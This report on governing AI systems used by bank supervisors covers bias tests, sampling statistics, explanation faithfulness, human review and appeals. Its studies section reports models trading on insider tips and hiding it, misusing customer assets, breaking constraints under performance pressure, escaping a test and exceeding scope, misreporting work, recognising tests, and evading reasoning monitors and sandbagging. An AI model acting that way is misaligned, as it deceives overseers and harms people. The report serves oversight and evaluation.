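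For a supervisory system, the feature might be a bank's home state. A system trained on American examiners' ratings could have learned to be lenient where the examiners were lenient. To test this, the authority writes two versions of each of 200 files, identical except that one places the bank in a strict state and the other in a lenient state. The system gives the same answer to both versions in 180 pairs. In 16 of the other 20, it flags only the bank in the strict state, and in four it flags only the bank in the lenient state. If the state made no difference, each of those 20 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The monitor therefore has good evidence of bias without needing to know which of the 200 banks were weak.

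A language model can give different answers when it is given the same file twice, so the authority should include some pairs of identical files to measure this variation. Random variation increases the number of pairs whose answers differ, but it shouldn't shift the answers in one direction.

Some features of a bank should change its ranking. If the mandate is mainly about harm to the financial system, a bank with £200 billion of deposits should rank higher for inspection than an otherwise identical bank with £1 billion. A system that ranked the two equally in 190 of 200 such pairs would be failing to apply a large part of its mandate. The authority could find this out in an afternoon, before officials approved any inspections.

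The method's weakness is that the features of real cases are correlated. No bank has £200 billion of deposits and a five-person compliance team, so the system's answer about such a bank may mean little. Removing one feature can also leave others that reveal it. A system that ignores the name of the state may still respond to the name of a local auditor, so the authority would have to test that too.

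### A goal and a rule in conflict

Several researchers have built scenarios in which a model can reach its goal only by breaking a rule. In the 2023 insider-trading experiment described earlier, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a trader at an invented firm, with tools for reading messages, checking the market and placing orders. They put it under pressure with a manager's message that the firm needed better results, a failed search for promising trades, and a colleague's prediction of a downturn. Then an employee told it about an unannounced merger.

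GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In about nine-tenths of those, it then hid the real reason from its manager. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or discouraged illegal conduct more strongly in the instructions. This finding is useful for wording instructions, but the model is now more than three years old and the rates are out of date.

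*Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), by Claudia Biancotti, Carolina Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, makes a broader comparison of nine language models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers asked each model to play the chief executive of a financial firm that owed money and could repay it by misusing customers' assets. They started with a standard scenario and changed one condition at a time, such as the executive's attitude to risk, the profit he expected or the regulation he faced. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each change altered the odds that a model would misuse the assets.

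The models differed greatly in how often they misused the assets in the standard version. The changes mostly had the effects that economic theory predicts, such as a cautious executive being less likely to take the money, but the size of the effects varied by model. A warning that halves the odds of misuse can sound more reassuring than it is, because it reduces a misuse rate of 50% to 33% but a rate of 90% only to 82%. An authority therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked on one model will make another safe.

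*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), by Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues, tested newer models. In each of its 40 workplace scenarios, an agent carries out several steps and its success depends on a performance indicator. Each scenario has one version that instructs the agent to reach the result and another in which the indicator only rewards the result, so any breach of a constraint in the second version is on the agent's own initiative.

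Across 12 models, the rate of violations ranged from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and nine of the models had rates between 30% and 50%. Gemini was among the most capable models tested, so greater capability did not by itself make a model more likely to comply. Models often recognised their own actions as unethical when the researchers asked about them separately. This is a concern for any authority that plans to rely on asking a model whether it understands the rules.

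These results are at most indirect evidence about supervisory systems. An authority doesn't ask its system to maximise profit, and a model playing a crooked executive may be continuing a familiar story. The researchers also designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so the rates don't show how often violations occur in ordinary work. On the other hand, the rules in these scenarios were fairly clear, whereas a supervisory system may have to interpret a phrase such as "unsafe or unsound".

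The performance indicators carry over best, because authorities have targets too. An authority could tell its system to close findings but forbid it to close any without evidence that the bank has fixed the problem. It could then vary the wording by adding, in half the runs, a message that the director needs 40 closures by Friday. If the system closed a finding without evidence in two of 100 ordinary runs and 11 of 100 runs under pressure, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The authority might then stop instructing the system to close findings, or have separate software block any closure without evidence attached.

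### Newer models and the recognition of tests

In autumn 2026, the most advanced models still had difficulty staying within limits. OpenAI had built a test for this after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in this test GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet in late September the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become less likely to leave a task unfinished, and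 OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In OpenAI's tests, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An authority that had approved GPT-6 Astra because of its 0% result would need to test each later version from the beginning.

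Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A good result in an obviously artificial scenario is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The authority can make its test files resemble real ones, with the same tools, formats and kinds of attachments, and mix some of them into the system's ordinary work. It would have to make sure that no letter about an invented bank reached a real one. It should also compare the test results with the system's real actions. If reviewers found no breaches in 300 test cases but six in 300 real ones, the tests would be a poor guide to the system's conduct.

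### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers can rarely read everything a system does, so they read a random sample. Suppose they check 300 actions and find no breaches. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance that one action is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At any higher rate, the reviewers would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. They can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about 1%.

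According to the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no breaches, the upper 95% confidence limit on the breach rate is about 3/*n*. If the system takes 100,000 actions a year, finding no breaches in a sample of 300 is still compatible with up to about 1,000 breaches a year.

| Actions checked, all clean | Upper limit on the breach rate | Possible breaches in 100,000 actions | Reading time at 20 minutes each |
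|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 hours |

An authority could tolerate 1,000 possible breaches if each were a wrong date in a summary, but not if each were a letter disclosing one bank's secrets to another. Sampling is not enough for such letters, so the authority needs a program that checks every one.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every breach they read and that the cases are independent. If reviewers notice only 60% of breaches, the upper limit after 300 clean cases rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If the 300 letters are 30 templates used ten times each, reviewers may have learned about as much as they would from 30 letters, which would put the limit near 9.5%.

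A random sample can miss breaches in a small but important group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 actions concern banks close to failure, that 100 of those are breaches, and that there are no other breaches. The overall breach rate is only 0.1%, so a random sample of 300 would contain no breach about 74% of the time. If the reviewers drew all 300 cases from those 1,000, they would expect to find 30 breaches. The authority should sample high-risk actions separately and report the result for each group.

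### Comparing decisions with what happened later

The authority can use a sample to check whether the system followed its rules, but it has to compare the system's judgements with later events to find out whether they were right. Banks have done this with their own models for years. The American standard was SR 11-7, guidance from 2011, until SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

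The differences matter because both the old name and the old text still turn up in discussions of AI. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It leaves out generative and agentic AI but applies to other AI models. An authority that borrowed it would therefore find it more relevant to a conventional model that ranks banks than to a chatbot that reads their board papers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance leaves out.

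The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world events, in light of the model's purpose. If the errors persistently exceed limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance adds that outcomes analysis helps to test expert judgement where a model relies on it heavily.

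One such test for a supervisory system is whether its probabilities are accurate. If it gives each of 200 banks a 5% chance of failing within two years, about ten should fail. If 18 do, the system has probably underestimated the risk, because a result that high would occur only about 1% of the time if the estimates were right and the failures were independent. But banks tend to fail together in a recession, so 18 failures in a bad year are weaker evidence of this than 18 spread over a decade. Danielsson and Uthemann want AI engines to state how accurate their recommendations are, and say that authorities are often reluctant to measure the accuracy of their own work consistently.

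Even here, bank failures are too rare to measure a system's catch rate precisely. If a system caught 15 of 20 failing banks, its measured catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. If it caught 75 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 83%, but at ten failures a year, collecting 100 cases would take ten years.

After two years, the authority knows how well a model predicted failures, but the supplier will have replaced that model long before then. The authority has to decide whether to trust the new version. It can run the new version on the old returns, but that version's training data may include news of the failures. Keeping the old version running alongside the new one would preserve the comparison, at some cost.

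Inspections give quicker results than waiting for banks to fail, and they partly avoid the problem that a warning can prevent the event it predicted. But inspectors who know that the system flagged a bank may look harder for faults there. The authority could therefore send them to 40 flagged banks and ten chosen at random from the rest, without telling them which were which. If they found serious weaknesses at 30 of the 40 flagged banks, the flags would be informative if only one of the other ten had such weaknesses, but almost uninformative if seven did.

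### The rarity of crises

Outcome analysis is almost useless for macroprudential policy because systemic crises are so rare. Danielsson and Uthemann put the frequency for a typical OECD country at one crisis year in 43. Suppose such a country adopts an AI system to prevent crises and then has none. If the system has changed nothing, the chance of *n* crisis-free years in a row is (42/43)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *n* reaches 128. The country would therefore need about 128 independent crisis-free years to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate of crises had fallen.

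Even if the system did nothing to reduce the risk of a crisis, there would be a 79% chance of no crisis in its first ten years and a 21% chance of at least one. Neither outcome would therefore show whether the system had worked.

A good system would also probably fail the test. If the AI halved the crisis rate to one year in 86, a country using it would still have only a 22% chance of going 128 years without a crisis.

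Pooling 32 countries gives 128 country-years in four years, but the calculation needs independent years, and the 2008 crisis struck many countries at once. If the 32 countries behaved like four independent groups, the test would take 32 years. Even then, it could show that crises had become rarer but not why, since new capital rules might have caused the decline.

Microprudential supervision offers much better evidence. A system that checks returns for errors makes thousands of decisions a month, and the authority can often find out whether a decision was right by phoning the bank. It can start the system on easy cases, measure the results, and give the system more freedom when they are good. Evidence on bank failures also accumulates, but more slowly.

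An authority can test a macroprudential system with scenario exercises, paired cases and checks on conduct. These tests can show that the system stays within its powers and responds sensibly to the size of a bank or a rise in mortgage debt. They can't show that its advice prevents crises, and neither can 10,000 accurate summaries of bank filings. The authority therefore has little basis for letting such a system act by itself, however good its record on routine work. Human policymakers have no 128-year record either, but they can explain to a parliament what they were trying to do.

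### Running several engines side by side

When few outcomes are available, an authority can compare AI systems with one another. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different AI engines from the firms they supervise, and take advice from several suppliers on important stability questions. They worry that if a bank follows its AI's advice and does something undesirable, an authority using the same engine may not recognise the misconduct.

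The benefit of using several engines depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three engines misses 10% of weak banks and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the overall error rates depend on how the authority combines the flags.

| The authority inspects a bank if | Weak banks missed | Sound banks inspected |
|---|---|---|
| any engine flags it | 0.1% | 27.1% |
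| at least two engines flag it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| all three engines flag it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The table's figures assume that the engines' errors are independent, which they rarely are. If half of each engine's misses are banks that all three miss, perhaps because those banks filed misleading returns, majority voting misses 5.8% of weak banks instead of 2.8%. The inspect-if-any rule is affected more, missing at least 5%, which is 50 times the figure in the table. The Federal Reserve guidance on banks' models likewise treats shared assumptions, data and methods as a source of risk that a bank should assess across its models together. Using different suppliers helps, but the authority should also vary the data. One engine could work from returns, another from market prices and a third from inspectors' notes.

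Choosing among the three rules also sets the weight on missed cases, as choosing between the two thresholds did in the earlier example. The authority should decide on the rule before it sees the results. Otherwise, an official who wants to inspect a particular bank could justify the inspection by citing any engine that flags it.

Danielsson and Uthemann do not propose a procedure for cases where the engines conflict. Averaging their estimates is often wrong. If one engine puts Northbank's chance of failure at 2% and another at 40%, the average of 21% is an estimate that neither engine made and that nobody can explain. A supervisor should first find out whether the engines used the same information. The second engine may have read a board paper about the sale of a subsidiary, while the first had only the quarterly return. If the information was the same, the engines may have interpreted the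 objective differently, with one estimating the chance of outright failure and the other the chance of a capital shortfall. The authority can correct that in the specification, and any difference that remains is a real disagreement about risk.

Supervisors can't investigate every conflict. In the example with independent errors, the three engines would disagree about 27% of the banks, or 270 out of 1,000. The authority could look first at large banks and at cases where the engines recommend very different actions, and let the agreed voting rule settle the rest.

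In an emergency, the authority may have no time to investigate why the engines disagree, so it needs a default response. Waiting for them to agree is dangerous when depositors are leaving. The authority could allow easily reversible steps, such as asking a bank for hourly cash figures, on the recommendation of any one engine. Freezing payments or imposing losses on creditors would need an official's decision even if all the engines agreed, because they may have been trained on the same few past crises and could all be wrong in a new one.

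## Reasons, human review and accountability

An official deciding whether to freeze a bank's payments will want to know why the system recommends it, as will the bank and perhaps later a judge. A language model can give each of them a fluent explanation in seconds, but that explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation.

### A record, an explanation and a justification

Suppose the system flags Northbank for inspection. The log shows that the model read Northbank's June return, estimated a 9% chance of failure and compared it with a cut-off of 5%. The log doesn't show why the model arrived at 9%.

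An explanation produced afterwards is meant to fill that gap. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, distinguishes interpretability, whether a person can understand a model's inner workings, from explainability, whether someone can explain its output to a person. A small decision tree is interpretable because anyone can follow its branches. To explain a large neural network's output, specialists have to use techniques such as SHAP, which attributes a share of the prediction to each input.

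For example, the model might give a typical bank a 2% chance of failure. Northbank's bad loans alone would raise this to 6%, its low cash alone would raise it to 3%, and both together would raise it to 9%. Bad loans add four points if counted first and six if counted second, so SHAP assigns them the average, five. Low cash adds one point if counted first and three if counted second, so its share is two. The shares add up to the seven-point difference between Northbank and a typical bank.

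These numbers describe the model and may be wrong about the bank. If the model learned from past examiners to ignore a danger, SHAP will give that danger a share of zero. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that small changes in the inputs can drastically change the explanation, and that specialists have no agreed way to test whether an explanation is correct.

A legal justification has to establish that the authority has the power to act, that the facts are true and that they meet the legal test. A score of 9% establishes none of these things. An official may have a good legal case against Northbank even if the system flagged it by accident.

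US consumer credit law is unusual because it ties the reasons a lender gives to how its decision was computed. A lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons, and if it used a scoring system, these must "relate only to those factors actually scored", according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The US consumer finance regulator said in 2022 that the duty applied equally to lenders using complex algorithms. The rule binds lenders but does not cover supervisors' letters to banks.

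### What a model's own account proves

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The team asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

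In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Their rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training than on size. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An authority that keeps only the final answer would therefore lose much of the evidence.

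The exact rates are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions with planted hints are also unlike bank files. But an authority can easily run its own version of the test by adding a consultant's letter praising Northbank's management to the file and running the system again. If the estimate falls from 9% to 4% and the reasoning never mentions the letter, the explanation has left out something that affected the estimate.

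Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They measured this with

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer predicts correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as health and business, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

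But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observer models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved and killed the men. A bank that learned of a similar reversal in its supervisor's system would have a strong complaint.

The evidence from financial data is less encouraging, although it comes from small, older models. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four models predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of securities licences in Hong Kong. They asked each model whether an input would raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, and compared the answer with the effect estimated by SHAP. When the models also gave a rationale, their answers matched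 SHAP for 29% to 57% of inputs, while guessing would have scored 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on an input's name, such as "profit", rather than on how they had used it in the prediction.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) offers a reason for such failures. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so an authority that tests its system without explanations and switches them on later is, in effect, using an untested system.

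Reasoning texts may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning had lower *monitorability* than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading it was less able to detect misconduct. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. An authority that upgraded would probably get a system that behaved better but was harder to check. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

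### Whether to insist on explainable models

Danielsson and Uthemann's 2024 paper called it essential that AI can explain its reasoning. By December 2025, Danielsson was advising authorities to redirect their efforts "instead of asking for the impossible". He argued that nobody really knows how a model reached a decision, that explanations produced afterwards are often wrong, and that reconstructing a decision years later is probably impossible. He also argued that forcing firms to open up their models would harm competition and help attackers.

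Pérez-Cruz and colleagues agree about the limits of the techniques but treat explainability as a matter of degree. They would let a financial firm use a complex model that falls slightly short of the required standard if it clearly outperforms a simpler one, provided the firm also had safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and an automatic halt in extreme conditions. They also suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on a simple one.

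That last suggestion is useful to authorities too. If a decision tree catches 14 of 20 failing banks and a neural network catches 15 with the same number of false alarms, one extra bank is too little evidence to justify giving up a model that anyone can read.

Both sides are discussing firms' AI. When an authority uses its own system, how much a poor explanation matters depends largely on whether officials can justify the action without the system. Inspectors who visit a flagged bank collect their own evidence, so a poorly explained flag may do little harm. An official who fines the bank needs reasons that hold up without the system. Danielsson may be right that a full account of the model is unattainable, but the authority can still be required to set out all its evidence and reasons for acting.

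### When advice becomes the decision

Danielsson and Uthemann say it may be "wishful thinking" for an authority to expect to avoid these problems by letting AI only advise. Once an authority relies on its system as heavily as the bank in the BoB thought experiment did, it can no longer do the analysis itself, and officials who cannot produce an alternative have to accept the advice. Danielsson adds that a promise to always keep a human in the loop is usually not credible if breaking it would save a lot of money.

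They also point out that an adviser influences a decision by choosing which options to present. Suppose the system tells an official that she can either freeze Northbank's payments today or let the bank collapse tomorrow, so she chooses the freeze. If a two-day loan against good collateral would also have worked, the system has made the decision by leaving that option out. It would help to have staff list the options before they see the system's list, as long as the authority still employs people who know enough to do this.

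This is a prediction, and Danielsson and Uthemann offer no data on authorities that have experienced it. Following good advice is not a fault, but a legislature usually gives an official a power on the assumption that she will exercise it herself. English courts, for example, can quash a decision if the official applied a fixed policy without considering the case before her. A bank could make a similar complaint about an official who approved every recommendation.

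### How well people overrule algorithms

In some cases, officials almost never overrule a program's decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

If reviewers rarely overrule a program, that alone does not prove that the review failed, since the program might have been right. Researchers therefore look at cases where the correct answer is known. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the supplied rating was right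 and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

People who overrule an algorithm often choose the wrong cases. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

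Officials have also caught real errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Besides the score, they could draw on their conversations with callers and on other records.

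Officials also do not necessarily trust a machine more than a person. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had just broken in the Netherlands.

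None of these studies tested bank supervisors. An authority that measures how often its own reviewers are right could mistake chance for skill. In the earlier example, the system flagged 50 banks, of which eight were weak and 42 sound. An official who cancelled ten of those inspections at random would be right 84% of the time on average, sparing 8.4 sound banks but also 1.6 weak ones. The authority should compare its officials' results with this chance rate and inspect some of the banks they removed.

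### Review designs that help

Explanations intended to help reviewers can make them worse at catching an AI system's errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who were simply shown the advice and an explanation. However, they still accepted some, and they disliked the designs that worked best. An authority that chose its review screen based on staff preference might therefore choose a less effective one.

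The cases of the judges and the hotline workers suggest that reviewers also need information the system lacks. A supervisor who has met Northbank's managers can add something to the score that she mostly could not if she saw only the system's summary. The authority should also make overruling a recommendation no more work than approving it. If officials have to write a page to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click, they will get into the habit of accepting.

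The authority can then test the human review. Over a year, it might slip 20 recommendations with known errors into the 400 that an official reviews, and if she approves any of them, withdraw them before they take effect. If she catches eight, the authority knows that she catches about 40% of such errors and can decide whether that is enough.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies can legitimise faulty systems. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

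### A system that cannot be punished

Danielsson and Uthemann call the principal-agent problem two-sided because an authority is a principal to both the banks it supervises and its own AI. It has to control both, while each bank has to control its own AI.

A human supervisor who makes a serious mistake may face retraining, dismissal or prosecution, but only retraining works on a model, which has no job or money to lose. The nearest equivalent to dismissal is switching the model off, which is an option only if the authority can manage without it. The authority could check this by working without the model for a few days each year, which would also show which skills its staff had lost.

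Suppliers respond to financial incentives, so a contract can let the authority withhold part of the fee if the system performs badly. It can also require the supplier to report every change to the model and give auditors access. But the statute places its duties on the authority, which cannot transfer them to the supplier by contract.

Identifying who was at fault is also difficult. In a Systemic Risk Centre article about banks' AI, Danielsson and Uthemann warn that it may be impossible to tell whether the institution, the vendor, individual executives or the developers were responsible for a bad outcome. A court can compare a human supervisor's decision with the guidelines she received, but in a trained model, they argue, the two are no longer separate. Both problems are easier to manage if the authority assigns each duty to a named person in advance.

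British regulators already require banks to do this for their senior managers, and the FCA and the Bank of England have applied similar principles to their own leaders. For a supervisory system, four duties matter most. Suppose Northbank fails and the system never flagged it.

| Duty | Who might hold it | What that person would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Head of supervisory policy | Why did a missed case count as only 20 false alarms? |
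| Approval for use | A board member | Which test results did you see, and what did they leave out? |
| Monitoring | Head of internal audit | When did you learn that the system was passing over banks like this one? |
| Decision | Northbank's lead supervisor | What did you know about the bank apart from its score? |

The person who monitors the system should not report to the person who approved it. Each also needs enough power to be fairly held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. An official with 36 seconds to approve each step would be in that position, and the person who designed the official's workload should be held accountable for it.

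### Giving reasons and hearing appeals

A bank that objects to a decision can usually demand reasons and appeal, although the routes differ. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, must give reasons for its supervisory decisions. A bank has one month to ask an internal board to review a decision, and two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court.

In July 2020 that court annulled fines totalling about €4.8 million on three Crédit Agricole companies. It upheld findings of breaches but held that the ECB had not adequately explained how it set the amounts. An authority would risk the same result if it let a model propose a fine and could not explain how the model weighed the severity of the breach.

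In the UK, the FCA and PRA must give reasons in the formal notices that precede many of their decisions. In many cases they must also show the firm the material they relied on and other material that might undermine the decision. The second kind could well include a log in which a second model disagreed with the first. The firm can refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, normally within 28 days. For many supervisory decisions, the tribunal can only dismiss the challenge or send the decision back for the regulator to reconsider.

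American courts judge an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, a rule that dates from the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision of 1943. An explanation that a model writes after a bank has sued would therefore be of little help to the agency. In 2019 the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. A court could object on similar grounds if an official acted because of a score and then had a language model compose a respectable legal reason. Banks can contest formal enforcement orders at a hearing and then in court, while disputes over examination ratings mostly go through appeals inside the agency.

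European data protection law gives individuals a right not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. Banks cannot rely on this right, but a banker might if an automated decision found them unfit to be a director.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to authorities because its definition of a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, includes public bodies. But its heaviest duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk, and its list of high-risk uses does not include supervising banks. The list does include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, which mainly financial firms do. A system that flags weak banks would therefore normally fall outside the requirements for logging, human oversight and risk management, and a flagged bank would have no right under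 the Act to an explanation.

Some supervisory uses could still count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers certain law-enforcement systems, such as those that assess the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. An authority that investigates insider trading as a crime would therefore have to check each tool against the list. The Act's bans, and its duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, apply whether or not a system is high-risk. For most supervisory systems, though, an authority that wants the high-risk safeguards will have to adopt them voluntarily.

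### Auditors and legislatures

Appeals only catch errors that someone objects to. A bank that the system should have flagged but didn't has no reason to complain, so an outsider has to look for such cases. Public auditors can do this if they have access and technical staff. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The other six had failings such as weak control over performance, possible bias or poor security.

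In 2016 the European Court of Auditors complained that the ECB had withheld documents the court needed to assess banking supervision, and the two institutions did not sign an agreement on sharing them until 2019. Before an authority signs a contract for a supervisory AI system, it should agree with the supplier what access its auditors will have to the system, including the supplier's test results.

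Legislatures can question the authority's leaders and change its mandate. They rarely have time to study individual decisions, and confidentiality limits what they can see. The ECB's supervisory chair can, however, brief senior members of the European Parliament in private. Legislatures would learn more by asking for a few numbers every year, such as how many recommendations officials overruled, how many planted errors they caught and what weight the system gave to missed cases.

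### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented cases of an automated public process that departed from its statute, although it concerned welfare recipients and used simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2016 the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. The law based benefits on earnings in each fortnight, but if people did not supply payslips, the program divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

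Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The program would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then flag her as having hidden income while unemployed, and the government would demand money back unless she could prove otherwise.

The program did what its designers had specified, but the specification departed from the statute. A monitor that compared the program's actions with the specification would not have detected this. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 on who had noticed the discrepancy.

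| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers | They advised that averaging income did not fit the legislation |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member | He ruled that averaging could not prove a debt; the government neither appealed nor stopped |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | He criticised the scheme's fairness but did not find it unlawful |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | He advised that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt |
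| November 2019 | Federal Court | With the government's consent, it declared one woman's debt invalid |

The first warning came before the launch, about five years before the court's declaration. By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, whose report they then used to defend the scheme. Carney's rulings had little effect beyond the individual cases because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

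The EU AI Act might not have covered such a program, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Having an official sign each letter would not have helped much either if the official had checked only the arithmetic.

Banks have better lawyers than most welfare recipients do, but a bank that depends on its supervisor's goodwill may prefer to accept a needless inspection rather than challenge it. An authority therefore cannot rely on the first bank it treats wrongly to go to court. When a bank wins an appeal, or an official's lawyer doubts that the specification is consistent with the statute, the warning should go to the monitor and to the person responsible for the specification, with a deadline for a written answer that the public auditor can read.
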